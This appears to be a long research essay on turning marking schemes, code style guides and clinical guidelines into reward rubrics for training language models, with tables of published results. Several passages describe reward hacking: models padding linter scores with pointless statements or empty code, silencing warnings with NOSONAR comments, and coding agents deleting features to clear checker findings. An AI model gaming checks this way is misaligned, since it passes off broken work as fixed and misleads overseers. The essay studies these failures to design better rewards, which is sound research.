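*EDIT* trains a model to mark answers, giving it the marking scheme and rewarding it for matching an examiner's mark. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) trains a model to score essays and write feedback, and uses a rubric to judge the feedback. A marking scheme could instead be used to train a model to answer questions. The model wouldn't see the scheme and would be rewarded for writing answers that satisfy it. There seem to be no published experiments that do this with an exam board's own schemes.

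A model that marks well could become the grader in such an experiment. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) says AI is "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking, and that Ofqual's rules don't allow AI to be the only marker. Those rules protect students and wouldn't apply to a training reward. But Ofqual also worries that AI can't reliably explain its marks, which would also be a problem for a developer trying to find out why a reward was wrong.

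The scheme for the sweating question works partly because students have limited time and knowledge, whereas a model could list twenty facts about sweat and probably include three of the four points. Long lists are hard to mark consistently even when students write them. In one of Morin and colleagues' examples, a student asked for features of fungal cells gave two correct ones and two incorrect ones. Some examiners ignored the mistakes and others took a mark away, because the scheme had no rule for this. Another board's scheme required examiners to stop after the second item if a question asked for two. This rule would be useful in a training reward because it would make the model choose its best points.

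### Correct answers that nobody expected

A scheme can also leave out a correct answer because its writers didn't think of it. Suppose a geometry scheme only covers solutions that use similar triangles, and the model being trained writes four correct solutions. Three use similar triangles and earn full marks, but the fourth uses coordinates and the grader gives it zero. Under GRPO, the fourth solution has an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58, so training makes a valid method less likely.

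AQA tells its English examiners to credit accurate and relevant answers that the scheme doesn't cover, and tells its science examiners to refer unusual answers to the lead examiner. Ma and colleagues told their experts to treat each scheme as a detailed reference rather than a rigid checklist, so that valid alternative proofs would get credit.

Language models can also recognise some equivalent steps if they are good enough. o3's marks differed from the experts' by 0.96 on average when it was allowed to accept equivalent steps, and by 1.10 when it was told to follow the scheme strictly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer to the experts under the strict instructions (1.23, against 1.34 when equivalent steps were allowed). A less capable grader may too readily accept a wrong answer as an unusual but valid one.

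The scheme's design also matters. The experts in the proof study noticed that the model-written schemes usually gave partial credit for steps in the official solution, but for one problem a human expert's scheme gave credit for how strong a result the student had proved, whatever the method. Developers could also run their own standardisation by sampling the model's answers before training, having experts mark the unexpected ones, and adding any valid alternatives to the scheme. They would probably have to repeat this as the model changed, much as *DR Tulu* adds criteria during training.

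### A trial on new exam papers

Researchers could test whether marking schemes work as rewards by training three copies of a model on past papers with a mix of points-based and levels-based schemes. Current models would probably have little left to learn from GCSEs, so university or professional exams would be better. One copy would learn from the published schemes alone, another from the schemes and marked sample scripts, and the third from rubrics that a language model wrote for the same questions without seeing the schemes.

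All the copies would then answer exam papers that were unavailable during training. Examiners who had gone through standardisation would mark the answers without knowing which copy wrote them, and a separate group of experts would judge unusual answers without using the scheme. If the published schemes were enough, the first copy should do as well as the second in every subject. If sample scripts helped only with essays, developers could use points-based schemes as they are but would need examples of marked work for the rest. If the model-written rubrics did as well, there would be little reason to use official schemes.

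## Code style guides as a source of checkable criteria

Programmers have already turned much of their style guides into software, whereas exam boards have to train people to apply their marking schemes. A linter is a program that reads code without running it and reports anything that breaks its rules. It can run with very little compute and return the same result for the same code every time, which no grader in the other three fields can do. Style therefore looks like the easiest field to turn into a training reward, but the rules a linter can check may not be the important ones.

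### Ten rules from PEP 8

*PEP 8* (van Rossum, Warsaw and Coghlan, 2001), the best-known style guide for Python, was written for the code in the language's standard library, and many other projects have adopted it. The table sorts ten of its rules. A repository is a project's complete collection of code.

| Rule | What checking it requires |
|---|---|
| Limit lines to 79 characters | A linter |
| Put imports on separate lines | A linter |
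| Leave two blank lines around top-level functions | A linter |
| Compare a value with `None` using `is`, not `==` | A linter |
| Group imports into standard library, third-party and local | The repository, to know which packages are local |
| Use mixedCase names only where they already prevail | The repository, to see the existing names |
| Don't break backwards compatibility just to follow the guide | The repository, to find code that relies on the old version |
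| Keep comments up to date | Judgement about whether they still match the code |
| Don't state the obvious in a comment | Judgement about what a reader already knows |
| Name public features for how people use them, not how they work | Judgement about what the name conveys |

The guide illustrates the rule about obvious comments with the line `x = x + 1`. The comment "Increment x" only repeats the code, while "Compensate for border" explains why the line is there. Both comments would pass a linter's formatting checks. A language model could probably identify the useful one, but it would need the rest of the program to check whether the line compensates for a border.

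Even the first four rules have exceptions that a linter can't assess. Van Rossum and colleagues advise programmers to "know when to be inconsistent", and their first reason for ignoring a rule is "When applying the guideline would make the code less readable". A linter that checks line length, for example, can't tell whether splitting a long line would make it harder to read. The other reasons are that the surrounding code breaks the rule too, that the code is older than the rule and nobody has another reason to change it, or that it must run on old versions of Python.

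A project's own guide takes precedence over PEP 8, which itself lets teams raise its 79-character line limit to 99 if they agree on it. A reward that enforced the 79-character limit everywhere would penalise a model for following its project's rules. When a repository includes its linter settings, the developer can easily fix this by using those instead.

### Linter scores as a reward

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, compared five rewards for training models to write Python:

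- format: whether the software can extract any code from the answer
- syntax: whether the code is valid Python
- static checking: the score from Pylint, a linter, divided by ten
- similarity: how closely the code resembles a reference solution
- tests: the share of tests that the code passes

Two small models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder 7B, were trained on AceCode, a public set of programming problems with tests. Both are diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and fill in tokens over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval, which asks for short functions, and LiveCodeBench, which is harder. A problem counted as solved only if all three separate attempts passed its tests.

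| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Format | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Syntax | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Static checking | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |

Training DiffuCoder on Pylint's score instead of test results raised its HumanEval score by 13.2 points. It also cut the time for each round of answers by about 9%, because the software didn't have to run the code. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the higher score to partial credit, since Pylint can rank programs that all fail their tests.

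This comparison doesn't show that good style makes code correct. The format reward, which doesn't measure code quality, gained 11.3 points on the same test. The comparison also has no figures for the models before this training, so the test-based reward may have made DiffuCoder worse, rather than Pylint making it better. Pylint reports real errors, such as undefined names, as well as style problems, and the experiment didn't separate the two. The other differences between the Pylint and test-based rewards were under two points, and each figure comes from one training run.

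Pylint's score worked less well as part of a mixed reward. Adding it to a reward based on format, syntax and tests left DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score almost unchanged (10.7 to 10.8, both below the 14.9 from tests alone) and cut Dream-Coder's from 9.3 to 3.9. During training, the total reward rose mostly because the models satisfied its easy parts, while the share of tests they passed stayed low.

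The experiment measured whether the code worked, but not whether people found it easier to read or change, which is what a style guide is for.

### Passing the check without fixing the code

A linter's verdict can be accurate and still reward useless code, as in this invented function:

```python
def median(values):
    """Return the median of a list of numbers."""
    return values[0]
```

The layout, name and docstring (the description in quotation marks) follow PEP 8, but the function returns the first number instead of the median.

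Pylint's default formula creates another opening:

score = 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + all other findings) ÷ statements

Pylint gives ten statements with two style problems a score of 8 out of 10. If a model adds ten pointless statements that Pylint doesn't flag, the score rises to 9, although both problems are still there.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of code from language models, including recent projects that train on violations reported by Ruff, a Python linter. In some of the reinforcement learning experiments, models rewarded only for quality learned to produce trivial code, such as comments or empty programs, which break very few rules.

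Kadam also tested ten techniques on four models, giving each technique the same number of model calls. The baseline was to generate several programs and keep the top one in a ranking based partly on linter-style analysis. Fine-tuning beat this baseline only on the number of analyser warnings, as did a feedback loop that repeatedly sent those warnings back to the model. A language model grading the code rated the loop's output lower for all four models. The loop also reduced correctness by up to 9.94 points on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval. Kadam found no clear loss on contest problems published after the models' training, so the drop may be specific to that older benchmark.

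Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own, can clear a complaint even more simply, by removing the feature it concerns. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects and asked agents to repair them. When given a commercial checker's findings, three Claude models each removed the new feature in 17 to 29 of 125 runs, usually by deleting its file. When the checker also warned them about deleted files, this fell to between 0 and 7 runs.

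The checker didn't cause the habit, however. The largest model, Claude Fable 5.1, removed the feature in 44 runs when it received no checker findings, only an instruction to fix any problems. Wynter studied models that were already trained, so the results don't show what training on a checker would do. But a reward that counted only remaining defects would give these deletions the maximum score.

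A model could also suppress a linter's warnings, since most linters let programmers mark exceptions in the code. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes a comment, `//NOSONAR`, that hides every warning SonarQube would raise on a line of Java. The system in that paper adds the comment on instruction, after deciding that a warning is a false alarm, which is a legitimate use. There seems to be no documented case of a model learning during training to silence a linter this way. A developer could guard against it by removing such comments before running the linter, though that would also penalise the legitimate ones.

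### Criteria from the repository

Standard linters can miss many defects. Nine free tools, with their usual settings, found 8 of the 31 that Wynter planted. Most of the 31 broke a project's own rules, for example by printing to the console from a background service or adding a command without its required test. The commercial checker found them all, but Wynter's company sells it and Wynter planted the defects, so 8 in 31 isn't a fair estimate of how many conventions linters can enforce in general. A project could also write its own linter rules for some of these conventions.

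The agents had similar trouble. Without the checker, they repaired nearly every defect visible in the code itself, but when a defect involved a project's architectural rules, they repaired it in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs. With the checker's findings, they repaired it in 35 to 45. The models could evidently follow most of these rules once the checker identified which rule applied and where.

Language models can write criteria for this purpose. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, gave an agent a description of a bug or missing feature and the repository as it stood before anyone fixed it. The agent explored the code and wrote yes-or-no criteria, each worth 1 to 3 points, in four groups:

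- which parts of the code the patch (the proposed change) touches
- whether it does what the description asks
- whether it avoids side effects, such as weakened tests or needless renaming
- how the program should behave afterwards

The target length of the rubric was 8 criteria plus one for every 12 lines changed in the real fix, capped at 60, so a 48-line fix called for 12. The agent saw this target but not the fix. It was told to write criteria that any correct solution could meet, and to give extra tests or documentation only one point each. A separate grader read the description, the patch and the criteria, without seeing the weights or the repository, and the score was the usual weighted sum.

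The prompt also has a place for audit feedback, so that the agent can write a new rubric if a review finds the first one defective. The main test used rubrics that the agent had written only once, so it doesn't show how much auditing helps. As a check, Gerek and colleagues scored the 500 fixes that the projects had accepted. These averaged 81%, but 47 scored below half. The cause could be an unnecessary criterion, a grading mistake or a real fault in the fix, and no person reviewed the criteria to find out which.

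The team tested the rubrics on 7,291 patches by 15 coding systems. The rubrics ranked a patch that passed a task's tests above one that failed them about 83% of the time. This measure is relevant to training because GRPO also compares attempts at the same task. The ranking was perfect on 27% of the tasks but no better than chance on 9%.

Some of the errors were serious. Four patches made the same one-line change to a setting, yet three scored 0.76 and the other 0.24. Another patch scored 0.943 despite a badly indented line that stopped the program from loading. A syntax check would have caught that line, so it makes sense to combine such rubrics with linters. Writing a new rubric for the same task changed a patch's score by about 0.11 on average.

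In other cases, the tests were at fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests written to validate one particular change can be too strict. In one of Gerek and colleagues' examples, a program crashed when it received an impossible year. Thirteen of the 15 systems handled the error sensibly, but all failed because the tests required the exact text "0-0-0", which the bug report never mentioned. Nine of these patches received full marks under the rubric.

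When used alone, the criteria about side effects ranked the passing patch higher 58% of the time, so they barely predicted test results. They may still be useful, since a patch can be tidy and fail to fix the bug, but test results can't show whether tidiness is worth rewarding.

Gerek and colleagues didn't train a model on their rubrics. The nearest example in a large training project is in the KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026). When the team selected examples of agents' work for training, it scored them on how well they followed the repository's conventions, among other qualities. In reinforcement learning, the largest part of the reward depended on passing every test. A grader with a rubric added feedback on how the agent diagnosed problems and checked its work, rather than on conventions. The report doesn't measure the effect of the convention scores.

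### Whether maintainers accept the patches

Maintainers decide which changes enter a project, so their judgments are better evidence than test results of whether conventions matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review 296 patches by AI agents for three Python projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing.

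The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers, who didn't know which patches came from AI, accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that the projects had already merged. Even experts on a project evidently disagree about what meets its standard.

The maintainers could refuse a patch because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code or was of poor quality. The quality category included bad style and ignoring the repository's standards, but also wordy code, so we can't tell how often style alone led to a refusal. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in quality. These are 2025 models, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, as human contributors normally do.

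Studies of real pull request rejections find that style plays a much smaller role. A pull request is a patch submitted for a project's approval.

| Study | Rejected pull requests by agents | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) | 92 | 4.4% had technical shortcomings: poor design, needless complexity or bugs |
| *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) | 600 | 23% duplicated other work and 22% had problems in the code, but the largest group had been abandoned by reviewers |

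The 4.4% in the first study amounts to four pull requests, none of them rejected for naming or layout. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites another analysis, in which code that didn't work was the main problem among rejected pull requests with review comments. In the sample for *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), maintainers also rejected some pull requests for being too large, all of them from agents.

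These findings don't necessarily conflict with METR's. Many projects run a linter on every pull request, so contributors can fix style problems before a person looks at the code, whereas METR's maintainers worked without one. A maintainer who dislikes the style of a useful patch can ask for changes, so the patch never appears among the rejections. When reviewers abandon a pull request, nobody records whether its style was part of the reason.

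### Easiest to check, least worth checking?

Layout rules are probably not worth training a model on, because tools already apply them. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should take over code review from people, points out that linters and formatters have long handled style automatically. A formatter rewrites code to fit the layout rules, and can correct line lengths and blank lines in a fraction of a second. Training on these rules also risks teaching the model tricks that raise its linter score.

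A formatter can't enforce the other rules in a style guide. It can't replace an obvious comment with a useful one or notice that a new function duplicates an existing one. These faults may not stop a program from working, but they make it harder to change. Kadam cites a benchmark, SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extended their own programs. Their code was 2.3 times as wordy as code in 473 open-source projects, and it deteriorated as the programs grew. Instructing the agents to write good code improved their initial code but didn't slow the deterioration.

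Code style is therefore the easiest field to check only if a developer checks only what a linter can enforce. Project conventions are difficult to check for the same reason as clinical guidelines, since someone has to find the rule that applies, and judging a code comment is more like marking an essay. Programming has an advantage over both medicine and essay marking, because a repository contains thousands of examples of what its maintainers have accepted.

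### A trial with maintainers

A useful experiment would train three copies of a model to make the same repairs to real projects. All three would earn rewards for passing tests. The second would also earn rewards for satisfying each project's linter, and the third for meeting criteria that an agent had written from the conventions in the repository. Researchers would run a formatter on every patch before anyone saw it, so that no copy could gain from layout alone.

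Maintainers would then review the patches without knowing which copy of the model wrote them, ask for one round of changes and give a reason for each request. The researchers should search the patches for deleted features and comments that turn off the linter, since maintainers might miss them in a long change. If maintainers accepted patches from the copy trained with the linter in its reward no more often than patches from the other copy, developers could leave linters out of the reward and run them afterwards.

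Researchers would need to judge the third copy on more than acceptance, because the benefits of readable code come later. They would have other programmers extend the accepted code some months afterwards, and record how long the work took and how many bugs it introduced. If the work took less time or introduced fewer bugs, that would be the best evidence that a style guide's harder rules belong in the reward.

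## How the criteria are combined into one reward

Maintainers won't merge a patch that breaks the program, however clear its comments are. Most professions have priorities like this, but a weighted sum of criteria can fail to preserve them, as it did in the chest-pain example. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether something similar happens in real training.

### Higher coverage, worse advice

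The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions from RubricHub, using rubrics of roughly 20 to 30 criteria and the usual weighted sum. They then scored its answers to HealthBench conversations on two sets of criteria, neither used as a reward. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on the criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is based on the 34 criteria that the benchmark shares across many conversations. They measure whether a reply gets the main decision right for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly or makes it hard to find.

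The smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5. The figures for trained models are averages of three runs. When the smaller model's training was repeated, most of the decline came in the first 50 of 300 steps, so early stopping would help only if it came very early.

One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model's reply was 10,890 characters long and met neither of the two criteria for that conversation. One of them was to avoid a referral so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

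DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the scoring instead of doctors. Its agreement with physicians on HealthBench's collection of physician verdicts was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. Mahmoud and colleagues had seen a similar reversal and attributed it to rubrics that leave too much out. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that adding up the points causes much of the problem by itself.

### Ruling out other causes

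The researchers changed one thing at a time and trained the 4B model again.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, with critical criteria worth three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum, with a strong penalty for moving away from the original model | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Sum, with one general criterion added | 33.7 | 34.2 |

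The length of the answers does not seem to explain much of the drop in appropriateness. The average answer had grown from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters, but answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. The penalty for moving away from the original model recovered most of the drop, but mainly because the model then learned very little.

Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to fix a rubric by adjusting its points. Only 13.5% of the criteria were critical. If all the criteria started with similar weights, the critical ones would still have under 40% of the total after tripling, so the others could outweigh them.

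The training data doesn't seem to be the cause either. A model fine-tuned on RubricHub's own example answers, each chosen from six for its rubric score, reached 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model. The result also doesn't depend on one grader, since GPT-5.6-luna ranked eleven models in nearly the same order. A grader from the same family as the one used in training measured a loss of only 8.2 points, so a developer who checked the model with a similar grader would underestimate the problem.

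In the last row of the table, adding one criterion to the ordinary sum recovered 8 points, although the researchers write that only changes to the way criteria are combined helped. The added criterion required the reply to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. They set this result aside because the criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. The result still suggests that gaps in the rubric caused part of the loss, as Mahmoud and colleagues thought.

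### Easy points first

When the reward is a sum of points, the points for a criterion don't depend on how hard it is to meet. Reminding someone to drink water takes no medical reasoning, while judging how urgent a case is takes a lot, yet both may earn the same number of points. Training would then tend to improve the model's performance on the easy criteria first.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small model on 321 requests, each with detailed instructions and about seven criteria written by experts. Criteria on style, phrasing and format improved most, while some on content and facts stayed unmet. On 81 other requests, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 by step 25, then dropped to 0.629 by step 45. This was one short run, and the researchers sorted the criteria by keyword and chose step 25 because it scored best. Answers at that step were a third shorter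 than before training, so a summed reward doesn't always lead to padding.

### Groups and failure clauses

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, called ProRubric, has a language model sort the criteria into two to five groups before training. The groups follow the stages of the task. In triage, for example, these are ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. A group of criteria earns its points only if all of them hold (the paper calls this a conjunctive group):

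reward = (total weight of the groups that hold) ÷ (total weight of all the groups)

The language model also rewrites each group of criteria as a short description that ends in a failure clause. If a reply meets the condition in that clause, such as delaying urgent care, the group earns nothing, whatever else the reply contains. The clause can penalise faults that none of the original criteria mention.

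In one example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 |
| Possible causes | 118 |
| Tests to expect | 36 |
| Clear communication | 20 |

The groups' scores are still added together, so a reply that fails to recognise the emergency can earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75%. Each group's weight is the sum of the original criteria's weights, so a topic could gain weight just by having more criteria in the old rubric. The group for possible causes has twice the weight of the emergency group. The emergency group also fails if the reply doesn't tell the user to avoid eating and drinking, so a reply may earn nothing for sending the user to hospital.

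Before training the model, the researchers tested what each reward would encourage. They edited its answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how much each reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Sum | Groups only | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
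| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, an answer that dropped its most important advice and named one more item would gain about 6 points, if the two effects add. Under ProRubric, its score would stay about the same. Failure clauses imposed a large penalty for the unnecessary test, but deleting the key advice still lost few points, probably because many groups had already failed and had no points left to lose.

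### Better than the sum, worse than no training

ProRubric reduced the damage in training without losing coverage.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups, with the original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| All criteria in a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| One overall mark for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

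The method in the last row worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, and it did as well as ProRubric without using any groups. The researchers accept that their results don't favour strict groups in particular. In all the better versions, the grader never scores a criterion alone and adds it to a total. With a single group, though, all eight responses to a question earned the same reward about two thirds of the time, so the model learned nothing from them.

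ProRubric's 36.8 is still 17 points below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers give two reasons. The untrained model scores well on appropriateness by giving cautious answers that leave out most of what the rubrics require. ProRubric also still adds up points across groups, so longer answers receive higher rewards, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters.

They describe this as a trade-off between coverage and appropriateness, but their own fine-tuned model avoided it, matching ProRubric on the full HealthBench (35.1 against 34.7) while scoring 66.3 on appropriateness. However, the model lost 5.7 points on the MedQA exam questions, where ProRubric lost almost nothing.

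The sum does help in some cases. On a separate measure of appropriateness, it raised scores by 16 points in writing, though it lowered them in medicine, science and dialogue. It also scored higher than ProRubric on ResearchQA (62.9 to 61.1), where a good answer covers as much of the topic as possible.

### The chest-pain replies under three rules

The chest-pain rubric has five criteria: emergency care (A, 5 points), warning signs (B, 3), possible causes (C, 2), rest (D, 1) and follow-up (E, 1). The table shows how the same four replies score under a simple sum, under two groups whose criteria must all be met together ({A, B} and {C, D, E}), and under a gate, where no points count unless the reply meets A.

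| Response | Criteria met | Sum | Groups | Gate on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | 8/12 | 8/12 | 8/12 |
| 2 | B, C, D, E | 7/12 | 4/12 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 5/12 | 0 | 5/12 |
| 4 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grouping lowers the reward for response 2, the informative reply that never mentions emergency care, but response 2 still ranks above response 3, which gives only the essential advice. Response 3 now earns nothing because it leaves out the warning signs, and its advantage under GRPO falls from 0 to −0.90, the same as that of the useless response 4.

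Grouping criteria can weaken the incentive to mention emergency care. Under the sum, mentioning emergency care always adds 5 points. When it is grouped with naming warning signs, it adds 8 points if the reply also names them and none if it doesn't. If the two are independent, grouping gives the stronger incentive only when the model names warning signs in more than five eighths of its replies.

The gate is the only one of the three rules that puts response 3 above response 2. But it gives responses 2 and 4 the same reward, and if none of the responses met A, the model would learn nothing from the question. It also increases the effect of a grading error. If the grader wrongly accepted some phrase in response 2 as emergency advice, that response's reward would rise from 7/12 to 12/12 under the sum, but from 0 to 12/12 under the gate.

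### Hard and soft gates

Several training systems use gates. GUIDER gives no credit for a clinical path if the final answer is wrong. Yu and colleagues mark some criteria as essential and set the reward to zero if a response fails one of them or only partly meets two of them. *CARE* (2026) does the same with criteria written to prevent reward hacking. *RUBAS* (2026), on AI agent safety, also has non-negotiable criteria, but breaking one penalises only the part of the rubric it belongs to.

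*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) divides criteria into required ones, bonuses that can only add to the reward, and penalties that can only reduce it. Suppose A is required and worth 1, and each of the other chest-pain criteria is a bonus worth 0.1. Responses 1 to 4 then earn 1.1, 0.4, 1.0 and 0, which seems the right order. This is the same as a weighted sum with 10 points for A and 1 for each of the others, so a weighted sum can rank one criterion above all the others. Ranking several criteria this way is harder, because each has to outweigh all those below it combined.

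Lv and colleagues tried a softer gate to address what they call false credit, where a criterion earns points although something it depends on has failed. For example, an answer might get credit for using evidence but have its facts wrong. In their system, GEAR, a language model marks the dependencies in each rubric before training. When a condition fails, the criteria that depend on it keep 60%, 20% or none of their credit, according to the type of dependency. If the other four chest-pain criteria depended strongly on A, response 2 would keep 20% of its 7 points and earn 1.4/12, below response 3 but above response 4.

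They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each rule on medical, writing and legal tasks, three times each.

| Rule | HealthBench (500 conversations) | WritingBench | PLawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 |
| Hard gates | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 |
| GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 |

Hard gates did worse than the plain sum on all three. Lv and colleagues suspect that the gates discarded valid partial credit whenever the grader, a small model (Qwen3-8B), made a mistake. The HealthBench rubrics also averaged 10.9 dependencies for 11.5 criteria, so this reward was much more heavily gated than one with a single requirement about emergency care.

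Some of GEAR's benefit came from stating the conditions. Writing each condition into the wording of its criterion, while keeping the sum, raised the average over the three benchmarks from 66.4 to 69.9, compared with 72.6 for GEAR. The choice of dependencies also mattered. When they were placed at random, the HealthBench score was 55.8, slightly below the sum's. People who checked 180 of the model's dependencies judged 91.7% valid, but the check didn't measure how many the model had missed.

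GEAR can't represent some relations found in professional standards, such as either of two drugs being acceptable, or strength in one respect making up for weakness in another, as AQA allows when marking English.

### Varying or repairing the criteria

Two other remedies keep the sum but change the criteria in it. *Rubric Dropout* ignores a random share of the criteria at each training step, the same ones for every response to a question. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing on the steps that leave it out. The table shows a stronger grader's average scores for Qwen3-8B late in training, with one run per version.

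| Share of criteria ignored | HealthBench-Hard | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

The best medical scores at any point in training were almost identical (31.2 with no dropout and 31.5 with 50%), so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. Much of the gain was in substance. At the end of the comparison, the model met 44.0% of the criteria on awareness of context with 50% dropout and 31.3% without, while results on communication criteria barely differed. Ignoring 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than ignoring none, as was giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most.

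Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the effect of randomly leaving some out. If three criteria cover much the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. A variant that removes similar criteria as a group gave better results at every model size.

Random selection works poorly for essential criteria, however. Whenever it leaves out A, response 2 earns full marks and response 3 earns nothing. A developer would probably want to keep A in every step and vary only the other criteria.

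*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the rubric before training begins. One language model writes a response that passes every criterion but has a serious fault. For example, the response might correctly name Paris as the capital of France but place it in Asia. A second model confirms the fault, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The system keeps a revision only if the faulty response now loses points and a reviewing model approves the change. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

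The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. That accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible faults instead of writing a faulty response. Rewards based on the repaired rubrics also gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three trained models, often by a small margin. The training used 2,000 ordinary chat requests, so it is unclear how well the method would work in medicine or law.

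Yang and colleagues search only for faulty responses that earn full marks. Response 2 fails criterion A, so the search would never flag it, even though its marks on the other criteria make up for the failure. The method can find what a rubric leaves out, but not a bad balance among its existing criteria. With the equal weights the system uses, response 2 would score 4/5, higher than response 1's 2/5.

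### Do written standards state their priorities?

ProRubric and GEAR both use a language model to group the criteria. A published standard would be a more accountable source for these groupings if it specified them.

Clinical guidelines contain some of the information needed to combine criteria into one reward. Their flowcharts put steps in order, and an early step such as ruling out an emergency is a natural gate. The grades they attach to recommendations are less useful, because a strong recommendation generally means that the panel is confident the benefits outweigh the harms, not that leaving the advice out of a particular reply would be a serious failure.

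A legal claim usually fails if one of its elements is missing, and the words "and" and "or" in a statute show which requirements are cumulative and which are alternatives. These rules determine whether a claim succeeds, but they do not measure the quality of a memo about it. A memo that analyses three elements well and overlooks the fourth may still be worth reading, and statutes do not specify how many points it should lose.

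Marking schemes come closest to specifying how to combine criteria, because they already give marks and maximums. Many mathematics schemes also state which marks depend on others, so that a student can get the mark for an accurate answer only after earning the mark for the method. Style guides give the least guidance on combining criteria. PEP 8 ranks consistency within a project above consistency with the guide, but leaves most of its rules unranked.

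*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that criteria with equal weights can contribute unequally to the reward when the grader gives scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose the grader gives 0.9 to good responses and 0.1 to bad ones on one criterion, but 0.6 and 0.4 on another. Good responses score higher on both, but the first criterion has four times the influence because the gap between its scores is four times as large.

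Without training a model, researchers could test whether a standard states its priorities. They would give a group of doctors a set of cases, criteria for each and the relevant guideline, and ask which criteria are gates, meaning that a reply must meet them before the others count. A second group would do the same without the guideline. If the first group agreed with each other no more often than the second, any gates would come from the doctors' judgment rather than the guideline.

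If the guideline did help, the next step would be to train copies of a model on the same criteria, combined in four different ways: a plain sum, hard gates where the doctors agreed, soft gates in the same places, and the same number of gates placed at random. Other doctors would compare the replies without seeing the rubric and count how often each copy left out the essential step. The comparison should also include a copy fine-tuned on good answers, since that method beat every summed or grouped reward on appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. If fine-tuning did best again, developers might not need a rubric reward for this task.

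## When the standard is outdated, contested or silent

A model that follows a guideline perfectly gives advice that is only as good as the guideline. Choosing the right guideline for every case, turning it into good criteria and building a grader that never makes a mistake would not change this.

Following guidelines usually seems to help patients. Unell and colleagues cite several studies that link guideline-based cancer treatment to better outcomes, including longer survival. These links may overstate the benefit, because doctors are more likely to depart from a guideline when a patient is too frail for the standard treatment.

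### Strong recommendations, weak evidence

Guidelines from the main American and European heart societies rate each recommendation in two ways. The class shows how firmly the panel recommends something, from Class I (do it) to Class III (don't). The level shows what supports the recommendation: A for several randomised trials or one large one, B for a single trial or observational studies, and C for expert opinion alone.

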